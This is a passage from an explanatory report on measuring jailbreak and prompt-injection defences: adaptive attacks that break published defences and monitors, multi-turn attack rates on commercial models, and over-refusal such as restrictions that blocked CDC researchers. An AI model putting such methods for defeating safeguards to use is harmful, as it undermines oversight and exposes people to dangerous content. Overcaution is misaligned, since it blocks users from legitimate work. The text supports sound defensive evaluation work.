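*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported ASRs near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, tuned it to that defence and used a lot of computation. The automated attacks generated inputs and used the results to improve them. More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition. Against most of the defences, the ASR rose above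 90%.

The clearest case for jailbreaks is circuit breakers, a defence that held up well in its developers' own tests but much less well against Crescendo. An attacking model that learned from its failures reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% against circuit breakers on HarmBench goals.

Knowing how a defence works helps the attacker further. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task to detect whether outside text has taken control of it. An automated attack that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time. People did better still than programs. On a subset of the defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. (Hundreds of people trying the same problem is also a very large budget.)

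Only two of the 12 defences, circuit breakers and RPO, were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The others dealt with prompt injection, so the study is stronger evidence about how researchers test defences than about any particular multi-turn monitor. Nasr and colleagues also set a severe standard, arguing that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard is reasonable for judging claims of robustness, but an operator may still value a defence that stops people who have neither the cluster nor the skill, and the team accepts that detectors have this more limited use. The hours that red teamers needed to break Anthropic's classifiers are a better measure of that kind of protection than an attack success rate.

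Fixed scripts have another weakness in conversations, because a later message may refer to an answer the model never gave. The MultiBreak conversations are fixed scripts, although Song and colleagues checked that they remain coherent from turn to turn.

A script can also make a model look less safe than it is. The human jailbreaks that Ha and colleagues replayed had all succeeded before, and Song and colleagues selected theirs for success. A high ASR on such a set shows that known attacks also work on a new model, but it doesn't estimate how often a typical attack works.

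If a defence stops all 100 attacks in a test, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result sets no limit on the success rate of other kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues write that even a good test can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

### What tests of current products have found

Conley and Chang's May 2026 study is one of the broader multi-turn comparisons of commercial models. ASRs ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on cut Grok's ASR to 43.47%, so a customer's choice of setting can matter more than choosing one model over another. The type of attack mattered less than the model. Average ASRs across the models ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, but the best and worst models were about 80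 to 90 points apart within each type.

The smaller differences between models are less certain than they look. The study counts 6,986 attacks, about 466 per model, but they came from only 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model. For GPT-5.4's ASR of 24.68%, the margin of error is about 4 points if every attack is independent and about 9 if all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together. With the wider margin, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, at 16.20%, could be due to chance. Cisco also chose some prompts because they were hard to resist, and the study does not report how well its judges agreed.

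According to Cybersecurity Dive, the five companies whose models Cisco tested did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

In July, the 88% figure reappeared in news about biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Cisco researchers got information about such weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The 88% is Grok's result from the May study, which covered many kinds of harm, but the headline applies it to these queries. The Next Web doesn't give a separate success rate for the biological test, the number of attempts or the method used to judge harm. The test shows that the safeguards of three major products could fail in a short conversation, but not how often they do. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can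 be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. Her statement is consistent with the arithmetic of retries, but it doesn't specify how persistent the user has to be.

It is also disputed whether such answers are harmful. Scientists gave The New York Times other conversations in which chatbots had advised them on biological weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers contained publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Experts quoted in the article also say that an attack would take considerable expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

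This disagreement is about what the judge should count as a successful attack. A judge that checks whether an answer is accurate and about a dangerous subject would count these conversations, while one that checks whether the answer makes an attack materially easier, the test in OpenAI's policy, might not. A chatbot can make an attack easier even with public information, because it can select, explain and correct what a beginner would struggle to put together. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some ordinary users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow. To measure the added danger, testers would have to compare what people can do with the chatbot and with a search engine, which is far slower than scoring transcripts.

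### Counting the innocent users

Developers are also under pressure to avoid refusing legitimate requests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse so often that they block health researchers. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

One way to weigh a low ASR against the over-refusal it costs is to imagine a defence that ignores what people write and refuses a fixed share of conversations at random. It would block attacks and innocent requests in equal proportion, so a real defence has to do better than that. In the tests by Miah and colleagues, STAIR cut compliance with innocent requests from 93.0% to 53.1%. Random refusal at a rate of 43% would do the same, and would also lower the ASR from 74.9% to about 43%. STAIR's ASR was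 31.4%. Nearly three quarters of its apparent protection could therefore have come from refusing blindly. (The comparison is a little unfair to STAIR, because an attacker who meets a random refusal can simply try again.)

Monitors with adjustable thresholds can be compared only at the same false-positive rate, because an operator can lower the ASR of almost any monitor by making it more sensitive. Nasr and colleagues note that many of the attacks that got past the detectors in their study looked like ordinary business messages. The detectors could not have caught these attacks without flagging many more harmless texts, and their false-positive rates were already higher than those of the other defences.

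Because XSTest contains only single prompts, testers of a multi-turn defence also need whole innocent conversations on the same subjects as the attacks, like those in TurnGate's test set. They need a sample of real traffic too, as Sheta and colleagues' experiment with synthetic chats showed. Real traffic shows how many customers a defence will wrongly refuse, and difficult innocent conversations show whether those customers will mostly be people such as virologists and security testers.

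Over-refusal tests also need a judge, which must decide how to count partial answers. If a chemist asks for exact quantities and gets a general explanation, one judge may count this as compliance and another as refusal. This choice especially affects defences that give cautious partial answers, so their results should list full answers, partial answers and refusals separately.

### What a sound report should state

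With invented numbers, a useful summary of a test might read:

*On 200 distinct goals, attackers who knew how the defence worked succeeded on 4% after one conversation, 15% after five and 22% after ten, with up to 12 turns in each. Two people checked 300 of the judge's verdicts, and their agreement with the judge was κ = 0.8. At the same threshold, the monitor interrupted 0.3% of 50,000 real conversations and 6% of 1,000 innocent conversations on sensitive subjects. It read one session at a time.*

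Reporting the attack success rate (ASR) at several attempt budgets lets readers compare the defence with one that researchers tested with fewer attempts. It also shows whether the ASR is still rising, in which case more attempts would probably achieve more of the harmful goals. The human check of the judge should use answers from the defended model, because a judge's accuracy can vary a lot between models.

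Evaluators should describe the attackers' skill, how much time they had and what they could observe, such as the monitor's scores. They should also disclose if the attackers had only a fixed script. Conley and Chang recommend publishing results for each type of attack and reviewing any model whose single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differ by more than 15 points. Eight of their 15 models would need such a review.

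The last sentence of the example states the observation scope, which determines which attacks the other results cover. If every attack in a test takes place within one session, even an ASR of zero is no evidence that the defence would stop a harmful project split across several sessions. To test this, researchers have to simulate mostly innocent users with long histories and count how many innocent accounts the system flags over months of use.
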